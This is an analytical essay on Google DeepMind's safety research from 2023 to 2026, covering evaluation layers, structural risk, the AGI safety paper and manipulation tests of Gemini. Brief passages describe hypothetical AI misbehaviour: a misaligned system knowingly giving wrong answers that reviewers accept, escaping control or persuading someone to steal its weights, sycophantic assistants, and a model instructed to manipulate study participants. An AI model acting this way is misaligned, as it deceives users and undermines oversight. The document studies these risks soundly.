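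Access to data also complicates the division. Application developers may hold private records of how consumers use a system, and the 2023 paper says this puts them in a key position to evaluate systemic impact. For example, a labour ministry may know that employment in translation has fallen, but not how many people have started using a particular chatbot to translate documents. It would need the company's cooperation to connect the two. The company would know about this use but might know little about what had happened to the translators.

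Weidinger and colleagues also noted that an organisation that develops both the model and the application may be responsible for evaluating both capability and human interaction. Google does both, since it sells products based on its own models. It would lead on those two layers and hold some of the data that evaluators need for the third, systemic impact.

The statement most relevant to prevention comes earlier in the paper, where Weidinger and colleagues wrote that interactions between the layers can be complex but are "often still within the control of AI system developers". They did not explain how often, or give an example of such control. Their clearest example of an effect that crosses layers is a system that works less well for some groups of users, which may lead to unequal effects on those groups in society. A developer could reduce this inequality by improving the system for those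 groups. The claim is less convincing for a fall in wages or a loss of trust in newspapers, because the developer controls only one of many causes.

The 2023 paper therefore gives AI companies substantial duties to measure social effects and to cooperate with others who measure them. It does not show that the companies can prevent all the harms they help to measure. It also does not say who should deal with a harm such as unemployment once a government has measured it.

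### Limits of evaluation and consequences for release

Weidinger and colleagues devoted several pages to the limits of evaluation. Nobody can test for unanticipated failures, and a general-purpose system has too many possible uses to test them all. Developers can imagine likely uses and test the riskiest first, but they still have to monitor how people use the system after release.

Some harms are hard to detect even when evaluators know what to look for, because the effect on each person may be small and its mechanism may be unknown. The paper gives the example of the link between social media and eating disorders among teenagers, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. Overall effects on welfare are even harder to detect, since people disagree about what welfare is. The paper recommends long-term studies that combine several methods, starting with qualitative work,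 but expects these only to reduce the problem.

Evaluation can itself do harm. To check whether a system works equally well for everyone, evaluators may need to record people's ethnicity or sexual orientation, which can threaten their privacy and force fluid identities into fixed categories. Some communities may prefer not to take part in an evaluation if it means being surveilled.

Evaluation involves value judgements about whose opinions to collect and how to weigh one type of error against another. The threshold for an acceptable score can also depend on the use, since factual errors may matter more in an application that provides news than in one that helps people write fiction. Weidinger and colleagues argued that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that gives weight to the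 people affected. A company that sets its own threshold in private would have trouble meeting this requirement, however good its measurements.

The framework also requires evaluation to have "real consequences". Companies should evaluate early enough to influence decisions and share the results with the people who make them. The evaluators should be separate from the developers, with enough staff and computing power, and should keep some tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Because tests before release will always miss something, any organisation that deploys an AI system also needs to be able to respond to risks it detects, for example by adding mitigations, delaying or cancelling the release, or suspending a system already in use until it has resolved the problem.

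This demand is easiest to meet at the capability layer, where developers can get results before release. Many systemic effects appear only after large numbers of people have adopted a system. To judge those effects before release, a company would have to rely on forecasts, small pilots and comparisons with older technologies, all of which the authors considered uncertain. Better evidence would come after release, when the company could still suspend the system, but people and businesses might already depend on it.

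## The 2024 papers that joined social and extreme-risk evaluation

In April 2024, a year before the AGI safety paper, Google DeepMind published two papers that built on the 2023 framework, which had set out what evaluators should do. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described how the company had tested its Gemini models for both social harms and extreme risks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if many people had AI assistants acting on their behalf.

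### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

The company's interdisciplinary teams tried to foresee harms using impact assessments of models in development, as well as research such as the 2023 framework. Staff also monitored incidents involving AI systems already in use, to check whether the expected harms were happening and learn about new ones. Earlier releases had suggested that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the evaluators paid particular attention to those subjects.

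A safety policy and the company's voluntary commitments to the White House then guided what it tested first. The policy contained rules on child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment, and evaluators tested Gemini Ultra, the most capable of the first Gemini models, against these rules.

Two internal bodies could request further work. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviewed projects on ethical and safety grounds, while the AGI Safety Council focused on extreme risks. Reviews of early models that handled images and video, for example, found that the company needed better ways to measure bias, and researchers adopted some existing tests and developed others. In one type of test, the evaluator shows the model a photograph of a person and asks about something the picture cannot reveal, such as the person's level of education. If the model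 answers anyway, it may be relying on a stereotype.

Developers ran "development evaluations" regularly during training to see whether the model was improving. "Assurance evaluations" informed the release decision, and the evaluators did not show the developers the prompts, as the 2023 framework had recommended. Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn how to interpret the results it was about to receive.

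Automated tools did much of the evaluation. Some graded the model's answers to fixed benchmarks, and others imitated human judgements of whether an answer broke the policy. Human testers also tried to provoke harmful answers and adapted their approach during the conversation, which exposed failures that fixed questions could miss. An internal committee checked how the company protected these testers, who had specialised training, limited hours, a living wage and the right to opt out.

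Outside organisations also tested Gemini. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that these tests produced insights the company would have struggled to get otherwise, although it had to provide computing power and engineering support. They gave no example of what the testers found, so it is hard to judge how much the tests added.

### Combining social harms with extreme risks

The paper distinguishes established harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, from emerging risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons. Different research communities usually study the two, but Weidinger and colleagues argued that evaluators could use many of the same methods, infrastructure and institutions for both. For instance, a secure way to give outsiders access to an unreleased model would help them test it both for bias and for dangerous advice about viruses. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that the communities should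 work together "rather than operating in silos".

This is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. Its most detailed examples concern bias, and it describes no bioweapons test in similar detail. Phuong and colleagues had published the company's tests for dangerous capabilities in a separate paper a month earlier. The company also still had a separate council for extreme risks. The paper is therefore better evidence that one release process covered both types of risk than that the tests had much in common.

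Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024) later listed the paper under research on emerging risks, although much of it is about established harms.

Nineteen people wrote the paper, sixteen of them at Google DeepMind: the lead authors Laura Weidinger, Joslyn Barnhart and Jenny Brennan; the senior authors Allan Dafoe and William Isaac; and Christina Butterfield, Susie Young, Will Hawkins, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Ramona Comanescu, Mikel Rodriguez, Jennifer Beroshi, Dawn Bloxwich, Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho and Iason Gabriel. Oscar Chang, Lev Proleev and Jilin Chen worked at Google Research. The company's website credits the paper to Weidinger, Shevlane and colleagues (2024) and lists 15 authors, adding Toby Shevlane and omitting Barnhart, Chen, Farquhar, Ho and Gabriel. Both lists include Dafoe, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, and Weidinger and Isaac, who had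 co-written the 2023 framework.

### Effects beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues repeated the 2023 framework's call for more studies of users and of society.

The work they described at the company was narrower. They wrote that their report mainly covered evaluations of the core models, and that the company focused on early signs of harm, such as outputs that might lead to it. Other teams tested the products built on these models, released them gradually to trusted testers and monitored users' feedback. The paper reports no study of Gemini's effects on employment or public trust.

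Part of the difficulty is that good evidence becomes available late, a problem the 2023 framework had raised and Weidinger and colleagues now called the Collingridge dilemma. They recommended testing at several stages, because early tests give developers more opportunity to change the model but measure actual harm less accurately than later ones.

The paper assigns developers part of the work of measuring systemic effects, as the 2023 framework did. Under its approach, late evaluations would also inform mitigation, but the mitigations it describes are changes to models and products, such as filters and further training. These could reduce how often a chatbot gives false answers, but would do little for someone who had lost a job to it.

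### What an advanced AI assistant is

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people instruct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for them, in line with their expectations. Such an assistant might organise a holiday, where a simple chatbot would only suggest hotels. The first examples had appeared in late 2023, so the 57 authors, seven of whom also wrote the evaluation paper, had little direct evidence about how people would use such assistants. Their method, which they called "sociotechnical speculative ethics", was to imagine future effects while drawing on evidence about the technology, its users and society. They thought that if they waited for certainty, it would be too late to intervene effectively.

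They also described alignment, the problem of making AI act as people want, as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant can do exactly what its user wants and still be misaligned if doing so harms other people.

### How helpful assistants can cause harm together

In the chapter on cooperation, Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Dafoe and Gabriel explain how this can happen even when no single assistant does much damage. Their main example is the collective action problem, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each can gain by defecting while the others cooperate.

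In the blog post that introduced the paper, also called *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagined thousands of assistants crashing a system by trying to book the same service at once. To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose that 5,000 people each ask an assistant to book one of 500 restaurant tables, and that the booking website can handle 10,000 requests a minute. If every assistant sends one request, the website keeps working and 500 people get a table. If one assistant sends 20 requests instead, it has a better chance of being near the front of the queue, and its 19 extra requests do no harm. But every other assistant has the same reason to send 20. If they all do, the website receives 100,000 requests and crashes, and nobody gets a table.

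If one assistant had held back its requests, the others would still have sent 99,980. No assistant malfunctioned, and no user meant harm. Apart from its trivial scale, the example fits what Shah and colleagues later called structural risk.

It also shows that the answer depends on whose behaviour could change. One assistant could not have prevented the crash, but a company that supplied most of the assistants could have done so by limiting each to one request. If the company supplied only a tenth of them, the limit would not have saved the website, and on days when the website coped, the company's customers would have lost tables to its competitors' customers. Gabriel and colleagues therefore proposed that, for cases a law can settle, a regulator impose common rules or developers agree on them, with penalties so that no company gains by breaking them on its users' behalf.

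Many cases are harder to write rules for. One example in the chapter is whether someone should buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that they can see from the street. People often settle such questions through social norms and concern for their reputation, and an assistant that only pursues its user's interests may have neither. The authors wanted assistants that could learn social norms and adapt as they changed.

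Assistants can also harm people by committing too firmly to a plan. In another example, Rita wants Japanese food and Robert wants Italian. If Rita's assistant books a Japanese restaurant before Robert's can respond, she gets what she wants. Users will then favour the assistants that commit fastest, and Robert may come to trust Rita less without either of them realising that the software was responsible. The paper's more serious example is elected representatives using such assistants to divide public money between schools and social care.

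Interacting systems can also set off a runaway process. On 6 May 2010, a fall in US share prices erased a trillion dollars of market value in about 15 minutes. Many experts blamed automated trading programs, which reacted to falling prices by selling more. A mechanism that paused trading broke the cycle, and prices recovered most of their losses within 20 minutes. Gabriel and colleagues recommended research on similar "circuit breakers" for AI assistants. Stock exchanges can halt trading on their own markets, but there may be no single place to stop assistants from many companies.

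The chapter also describes how assistants might solve collective action problems. They could share route information to reduce traffic jams, run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful, or help people with different political views find common ground. Whether these benefits outweigh the risks would depend on how developers design the assistants and on the rules they follow.

### Misinformation, access and jobs

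Misinformation can spread through a similar mechanism. An assistant that learns to please its user may give answers that fit the user's political views. Each user may be satisfied, but users with different views could end up with fewer facts in common. Gabriel and colleagues also worried that people would trust a familiar assistant too readily, that low-quality AI content would fill the internet, and that propagandists would use assistants to covertly influence voters. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how common misinformation was on social media and how much it changed political beliefs.

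The chapter on access considers people who cannot use an assistant or who have a worse one. For example, Black users of voice assistants have reported changing how they speak so that the software understands them. The harm would grow if hospitals or phone companies required people to deal with them through an assistant. Someone who could not afford one, or whose assistant worked badly in their language, might then be unable to book an appointment.

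The paper found little sign by early 2024 that AI had reduced total employment. In a study of almost 100 finance and manufacturing firms that used AI, nearly 80% reported no change in their number of jobs. AI raised productivity in some experiments, where customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour and programmers finished a set task almost 60% faster. The authors cautioned that most AI applications had not yet been especially transformative and that effects on employment take time to appear. They also had no substantial research on the total economic effect of AI assistants, so they relied on evidence about AI in general and on case studies of teaching and programming.

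### Recommendations to developers and governments

The chapters on society make recommendations to both developers and governments, and sometimes ask them to act together. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Build agreed rules into assistants and look for harmful feedback loops | Regulate independently, possibly with the power to make a developer reverse a release |
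| Access | Involve marginalised groups from the start of the design process | Consider laws on accessibility |
| Misinformation | Limit personalisation, make assistants cite sources and improve detection of AI-generated content | Require labels on AI-generated content and support public education |
| Economy | Help choose which useful assistants to prioritise and support training | Monitor effects on work, fund research and strengthen the social safety net |

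Gabriel and colleagues therefore say developers should help measure and reduce systemic effects. How much developers can do varies by subject. They have the largest role on misinformation, because they decide how far an assistant adapts to its user's opinions. Governments have most of the work on jobs, but developers have some influence through their choice of which assistants to build. This goes further than the 2021 report, which had no specific remedy for job losses. Gabriel and colleagues also warned that governments could stifle innovation or protect obsolete jobs if they tried too hard to steer the technology.

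For measurement, the paper uses the three layers of the 2023 framework and divides responsibility for them in much the same way. The cooperation chapter adds a reason to keep measuring after release. Small controlled experiments cannot reproduce the effects of assistants on a whole society, so the chapter advises scepticism about any pre-release claim that an assistant is safe. It calls for continuous monitoring that includes people who do not use assistants, since they can still be affected, for example by losing a restaurant table to someone else's assistant.

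## The 2025 AGI safety paper and its exclusion of structural risk

In April 2025, a year after Gabriel and colleagues asked developers to help reduce the social effects of AI assistants, Google DeepMind published an AGI safety paper with a much narrower scope. In it, Shah and colleagues describe measures against severe harm that users intend or that AI systems knowingly cause. They give structural risk about one page out of 145 and leave remedies for it to future work.

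### Sorting risks by their remedies

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by outcomes such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. They do so because the mitigations that apply depend largely on who has bad intent. A developer can guard against malicious users by vetting customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests. If an AI system works against the developer's wishes, vetting customers doesn't help, and the developer has to train the system better and set tighter limits on what it can do.

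One outcome can therefore fall into several areas. For example, the first International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as one subject with three forms. Shah and colleagues put each form in a different area. Loss of control is misuse if someone deliberately frees an AI system from control, misalignment if the system escapes control without anyone intending it to, and structural risk if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control. Excluding structural risk removes only the gradual form from the paper's scope.

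According to the paper, the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI system might persuade a criminal to help it steal its own weights. This would be both misalignment and misuse, and a developer would need measures against each. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's core contributors, said in an interview on an AI safety podcast that the main benefit of the areas was to organise mitigation strategies (Filan, 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*). He named AI suffering as a risk that the paper does not cover, although its page on structural risk mentions that AI systems might become conscious.

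### The four areas

Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm that its developer does not want. The paper's example is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, such as by giving a confident answer that it knows is wrong but human reviewers accept. "Knowingly" is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering any cause of harm that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. A loan-approval system is misaligned if it rejects more applicants from a minority group because some part of it responds to their background, even if it could never explain its decisions. This harm would fall under discrimination in the 2021 list.

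A mistake is a harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. An AI agent running a power grid, for instance, might overload a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. The harm must come from a short sequence of outputs, during which conditions in society stay roughly the same.

Structural risk covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. No single change to a person's behaviour, or to a system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented these harms. For example, AI systems might take over political and economic responsibilities one at a time until people no longer control their own institutions.

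Shah and colleagues write that evaluators can assess misalignment by examining the model, at least for specific inputs, but that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risk requires looking at the wider setting in which people use the model.

The definitions of the four areas leave out at least one case, in which a company deliberately builds an AI system to do harm. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm the developer did not intend, and the paper later describes structural risks as harms nobody intends.

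### Structural risk as a counterfactual test

Under the definition of structural risk, a harm is not structural if it would have been prevented by one person behaving differently, one AI system having different goals, or one system having better safety controls, such as monitoring.

The wording is ambiguous. It presumably refers to the people and systems directly involved, rather than to someone with authority over all of them. A prime minister who bans a product is one person, and if her decision counted, very few harms would be structural. The paper also includes organisations among the participants but not among the things to change. The example below avoids this problem by assuming that each company runs one AI system, so changing the company's behaviour has the same effect as changing its system.

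In an invented example, readers stop trusting the news once AI writes more than 50% of articles. Ten companies each use AI to produce 6% of all articles, or 60% in total. If one company switched to human writers, 54% of articles would still be AI-written and readers would still distrust the news. The harm is structural because no company could have prevented it alone.

Now suppose that one company's synthetic articles make up 15% of all articles and those of the other nine make up 5% each. The total is still 60%, but if the largest company replaced its synthetic articles, the synthetic share would fall to 45% and trust would survive. The harm therefore no longer counts as structural, although readers saw the same proportion of synthetic articles in both cases.

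| Companies using AI | Synthetic share | Share after the largest company switches to human writers | Structural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with 6% each | 60% | 54% | Yes |
| One with 15%, nine with 5% each | 60% | 45% | No |
| One with 12%, eight with 6% each | 60% | 48% | No |

The label therefore depends on market share. With a total of 60%, the harm is structural only if every company produces less than 10%. In the last row, two of the ten equal companies merge, and the harm stops being structural even if the merged company publishes the same articles as before.

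As with the restaurant-booking assistants, whether the harm is structural also depends on whose behaviour could change. If all ten publishers used the same model, its developer could prevent the harm by stopping the model from writing news. The harm would then not be structural, however small each publisher was.

Competitors' reactions can change the answer again. If the company with 15% switched to human writers, it might lose business to rivals that produced more AI articles. If those extra articles replaced more than a third of the AI articles the company had stopped producing, the synthetic share would pass 50% again. The test is therefore easy to apply in an invented example where competitors don't react, but much harder in a real market.

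The harm in the case with the 15% company does not fit the other three areas either. Nobody intended it, the AI systems wrote what their owners wanted, and the harm built up over far more than a short sequence of outputs.

### A second definition and the paper's examples

The page on structural risk, which cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, has a different definition that solves this problem. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks there as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over enough time that people could in principle counteract them. By this definition, the collapse of trust in news is structural if it happens slowly, whatever the companies' market shares.

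However, the second definition excludes some cases that the first includes. For example, the website crash that Gabriel and Manzini imagined would pass the counterfactual test but happen too quickly to count under the second definition.

The paper lists examples of structural risk at three levels. For individuals, AI companions and entertainment could distract people from real relationships, automation could undermine their sense of achievement, and they might no longer know which information to trust. For societies, misinformation and inequality could make democracies harder to run, and surveillance could help dictatorships last. People could also lock in their present values if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for moral decisions. At the global level, AI could make deniable attacks easier and upset the balance between attack and defence.

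Several of these examples fit the definitions badly. If everyone relied on one assistant, changing that system might well reduce the harm, for instance by making it present several moral views. A dictator who uses AI for surveillance acts intentionally, and so does a government that launches a deniable attack. These examples make more sense if "structural" refers to how AI changes the conditions in which people act, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario. The paper's list therefore shows what was left out more accurately than either definition does.

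### The reasons for leaving it out

In their summary, Shah and colleagues say they exclude structural risks because they are a much bigger category, each risk often needs its own approach, and they are much harder for a developer to address, since they often require new norms or institutions.

Size alone is a weak reason to exclude structural risk. Misuse is also a large category, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and political manipulation, but the paper can cover it because similar measures apply to all of these. A developer can use the same monitoring and security to block access to several dangerous capabilities. The size of the structural category matters mainly because its remedies have less in common.

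The examples support the claim about separate remedies. Redesigning AI companions would not stop deniable attacks between states. But this partly results from how the authors defined their areas. They wanted each area to contain risks with similar mitigations, and structural risk does not meet that standard. It is more like a category for whatever remains after bad intent and simple error. Some structural risks are also caused by competition between developers, so common safety standards could reduce several of them at once.

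The strongest reason for excluding structural risk is that addressing it requires new norms or institutions. In the first version of the news example, no company can prevent the harm, even with a detailed technical plan. The same is true of many effects on jobs and political power. It is less true of AI companions, because a developer can decide whether its own product encourages people to spend less time with their friends.

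Preventing misuse also requires cooperation. Shah and colleagues point out that if only one developer protects its models, an attacker can switch to a less secure model. They describe in detail what a single developer should do and leave the agreement between developers to governance. They could have treated some structural risks the same way. Their plan against misuse includes work outside the company, such as using AI to strengthen infrastructure against cyberattacks. Filan suggested that using AI to make vaccines easier to develop would also belong in the plan, and Albanie agreed.

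The page on structural risk also defends the exclusion on political grounds, because it may take a broad public discussion to decide what would count as a solution. This is a good argument against letting an AI company decide alone how much political authority AI systems should have, but the company could still study the problem or describe the options.

Together, these reasons justify not promising a technical solution to structural risk. They don't explain as well why the paper has so little on the parts of the problem a developer could help with. They all concern mitigation, and none is a reason not to measure structural risks.

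### Other limits on the paper's scope

The exclusion of structural risk is separate from the paper's limit to severe harm, which applies to every area of risk. Shah and colleagues do not set an exact threshold for severity. Harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, do not count as severe, but the permanent destruction of humanity clearly does. They write that society should decide about the cases in between.

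For most other risks, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" recommends "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and adds safeguards for the problems it finds. Acting too early can reduce the benefits without making anyone safer, and the paper cites airline deregulation, which brought economic gains without making flying more dangerous. But developers cannot wait for a severe harm to occur before acting. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

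Some structural risks may therefore fall outside the paper both because the harm is not severe enough and because its cause is structural. Loneliness caused by AI companions, which is on the list of structural risks, might be one example. A permanent loss of human control over government would surely be severe, so if it happened gradually, only its structural cause would exclude it. The paper acknowledges that its examples may or may not count as severe harm.

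They exclude mistakes for a different reason, because they consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering already makes catastrophic human errors rare, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. On this point they cite Leveson, whose work Weidinger and colleagues had used to argue that testing an AI system in isolation is not enough.

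Shah and colleagues do see two settings in which a mistake might cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research could inadvertently invent something dangerous, or armed forces could deploy an unreliable system because they feared falling behind their rivals. The military case also has a structural cause, since competition leads to the deployment.

Although the paper excludes mistakes from its scope, it offers four measures against them: make AI systems more capable, keep them out of situations with extreme stakes, check their actions before they take effect, and deploy them in stages. It has no similar list for structural risks. The authors do not defend excluding structural risks by claiming that they are unlikely.

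They also postpone work on superintelligence, but their reason there is that they do not yet know what it could do. That reason does not apply to most of their examples of structural risk. People already use AI companions, for example, and AI already writes news articles.

### What the paper offers on structural risk

Shah and colleagues describe governance as "equally if not more important" than technical work, and they hope their paper will help developers agree on standards. They nonetheless put governance outside the paper's scope. They say that someone should address these problems, but not which institutions should do so or what rules those institutions should adopt.

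On the technical side, the paper argues that better alignment methods would help regulators apply "fuzzy specifications", meaning rules that nobody can state exactly. For example, a regulator might want AI companions to encourage their users' friendships. This is hard to turn into a precise instruction because good advice depends on the person and the situation. If developers could reliably train models to follow such aims, regulators would have more rules to choose from.

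In the news example, rules can succeed where one company's restraint fails. If one of the ten equal companies replaced all its AI articles, the synthetic share would fall by only six percentage points. If a rule made each company replace a sixth of its AI articles, the share would fall by ten points, to 50%, and trust would survive. Better alignment might help implement the rule, for example by training models to recognise when a request would produce a news article, but it would not create the regulator, settle what share of synthetic news is acceptable or make every company comply.

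Alignment could also make some structural risks worse. A model that reliably follows its owner's wishes would be useful to a dictator as well as to a democratic government. Alignment can help reduce structural risk, but whether it does therefore depends on institutions that the paper leaves to others.

Concordia is a tool that simulates societies of AI agents. In the paper's section on the benefits of AGI, Shah and colleagues suggest that such simulations could help people study how misinformation spreads, how financial markets behave and what effects policies have. They present this as a benefit for social science rather than as part of their safety plan, though it could help evaluators understand structural risks before they cause harm.

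### Reactions to the exclusion

The exclusion is harder to notice in the company's blog post announcing the paper than in the paper itself. Dragan and colleagues wrote in the post that the paper explored all four areas "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", but did not say that two of the areas were out of scope. They did point to the company's other research on bias and harmful content, and call for an internationally coordinated approach to governance.

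Early coverage gave a similar impression. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* reported that the paper discussed each category and offered ways to reduce the risks, including policy changes. In issue 407 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark wrote that DeepMind "tackles four main classes of risk". Neither mentioned the exclusion, and both overstated how much the paper covers structural risk. Fortune (2025) instead highlighted criticism from some experts that the concept of AGI was too vague, and the timeline too uncertain, to evaluate properly.

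The AI policy blogger thezvi discussed the exclusion in *On Google's Safety Plan* and largely accepted it. He wrote that Google was in no position to solve some of these problems and could only identify them, since it "doesn't get to Do Governance". He praised the authors for laying out the whole problem and saying which parts they were working on.

He was more critical of the four areas, which he called "a taxonomy of fault". His main objection concerned a person who lets an AI system make more and more of their decisions and gradually loses the ability to run their own life. In such a case, nobody has misused the system, and it may have given good advice every time. thezvi agreed that the structural category fits cases where many people lose control together, but he thought it missed the case of one person and their AI system, even if the same thing was happening to many people separately.

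The objection is sound under the counterfactual test, because the person could have prevented the harm by relying on the system less, so the harm is not structural. It could be structural under the second definition, because nobody intended it and it developed slowly. The paper's own examples of AI companions and lost achievement have the same problem, since they can also affect one person at a time.

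He also saw a less convincing gap, in which a user asks for something harmful by mistake and an AI system does exactly as asked. Under the paper's definitions, this would usually count as a mistake if the system did not know about the harm, and as misalignment if it knew and the developer would have objected.

The interview with Albanie is the closest the authors have come to a reply. Filan recorded it soon after the paper came out, which left little time for considered criticism. Albanie had worked mainly on the paper's assumptions about AI progress. Filan asked which requests from one AI system to another would be dangerous. Albanie said that the paper had deferred the question, but he expected much more work on it as AI systems became more capable. He added that the paper's approach did not explicitly handle risks that build up across many actors, perhaps using AI from different developers.

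Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who also co-wrote the paper, told Axios that AGI would be a very powerful technology and that it "can and should be regulated".

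## What Google DeepMind has studied and tested since April 2025

Google DeepMind kept studying how AI affects people after it published the AGI safety paper, and it now uses some of that research to test new models. Most of this work concerns manipulation. In September 2025 the company added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. Its researchers have since published tests of a Gemini model on more than 10,000 people. The company's research on economies of AI agents is at an earlier stage, and its papers propose rules that someone would still have to implement and enforce.

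### The manipulation threshold

Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new evaluations with human participants.

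Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires that a model at this threshold be able to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. It must also be reasonable to expect this to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The policy puts no number on any of these conditions. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

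Google classes manipulation as misuse, so the framework focuses on people who would use a model to manipulate others. It fits less well with the problem Gabriel and colleagues described, in which assistants tell users what they want to hear. That could damage public debate as much as a propaganda campaign without anyone intending it.

### What the threshold triggers

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level for early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually centres on new safeguards. If they conclude the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may instead just adjust the alert threshold.

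A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards before Google releases it outside the company. These may include further safety training, monitoring, identity checks and account suspensions. Staff test whether people can get round the safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether Google can release the model.

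Google also recommends a minimum level of security for the model's weights, since anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Version 3.1 raised this level for manipulation so that it protects against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google decided against costlier security partly because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The policy cites no measurements to support this claim about systemic impact.

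When staff judge the remaining risk, they may consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival already offers an equally manipulative model with weak safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company, but it can allow harm to continue when every company follows it. If ten companies each had a model that could manipulate voters, each could correctly conclude that its own model makes little difference given the other nine, and all ten models would stay on the market. As in the earlier news example, no single company could prevent the harm.

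Google acknowledges part of this problem. It writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that its security recommendations have limited value unless the whole field follows them.

### How the researchers tested manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Laura Weidinger, the first author of the 2023 framework, co-wrote the paper. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

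The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, relies on evidence the person can examine. On this definition, even a failed attempt to manipulate someone is a harm. A successful attempt may also lead the person to act against their own interests. They measured attempts and results separately.

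Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that argued for one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as persuading the participant to support a policy. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

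Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Someone who moved from 60 to 90 after hearing arguments in favour had strengthened their belief, while someone who moved from 40 to 70 had changed sides. Participants could also act on their opinions, which sometimes meant giving up a bonus payment. They learned at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Subject | Decision | Ways to act on it | Gemini compared with the cards |
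|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition or donate part of a bonus | Both versions had more effect on beliefs and petitions, with no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | How to divide money between a safe and a risky fund | See an adviser or invest a bonus | Both versions had more effect on beliefs and investment, with no clear difference in requests for advice |
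| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | See an adviser or give up a bonus for a trial | The version told to manipulate made more people change sides; the other strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did |

Akbulut and colleagues report the size of these effects as odds ratios. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people who read the cards changed sides, and 40 out of 100 who talked to the model did. The odds would be 30 to 70 for the cards and 40 to 60 for the model, an odds ratio of about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had no more effect than the cards.

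The researchers had another language model look for eight manipulation techniques in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They had checked its judgements against human annotators' judgements. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal.

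### What the results mean

The instructions made manipulative responses more than three times as common, but in the public policy studies they made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or signed the petition. An evaluator who counted only manipulative responses would have expected the instructions to make the model much more effective.

Some techniques may have been counterproductive. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

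The comparison with the cards also doesn't separate manipulation, which undermines people's reasoning, from ordinary persuasion. Unlike the cards, Gemini could answer questions and respond to objections, so people may have changed their minds because of ordinary arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

The differences between topics are also hard to interpret. Gemini had the most effect in finance and the least in health. Its safety training may have made it more cautious and less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful. But the health cards it was compared with were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. This would make Gemini look weaker on health even if its own effect were the same.

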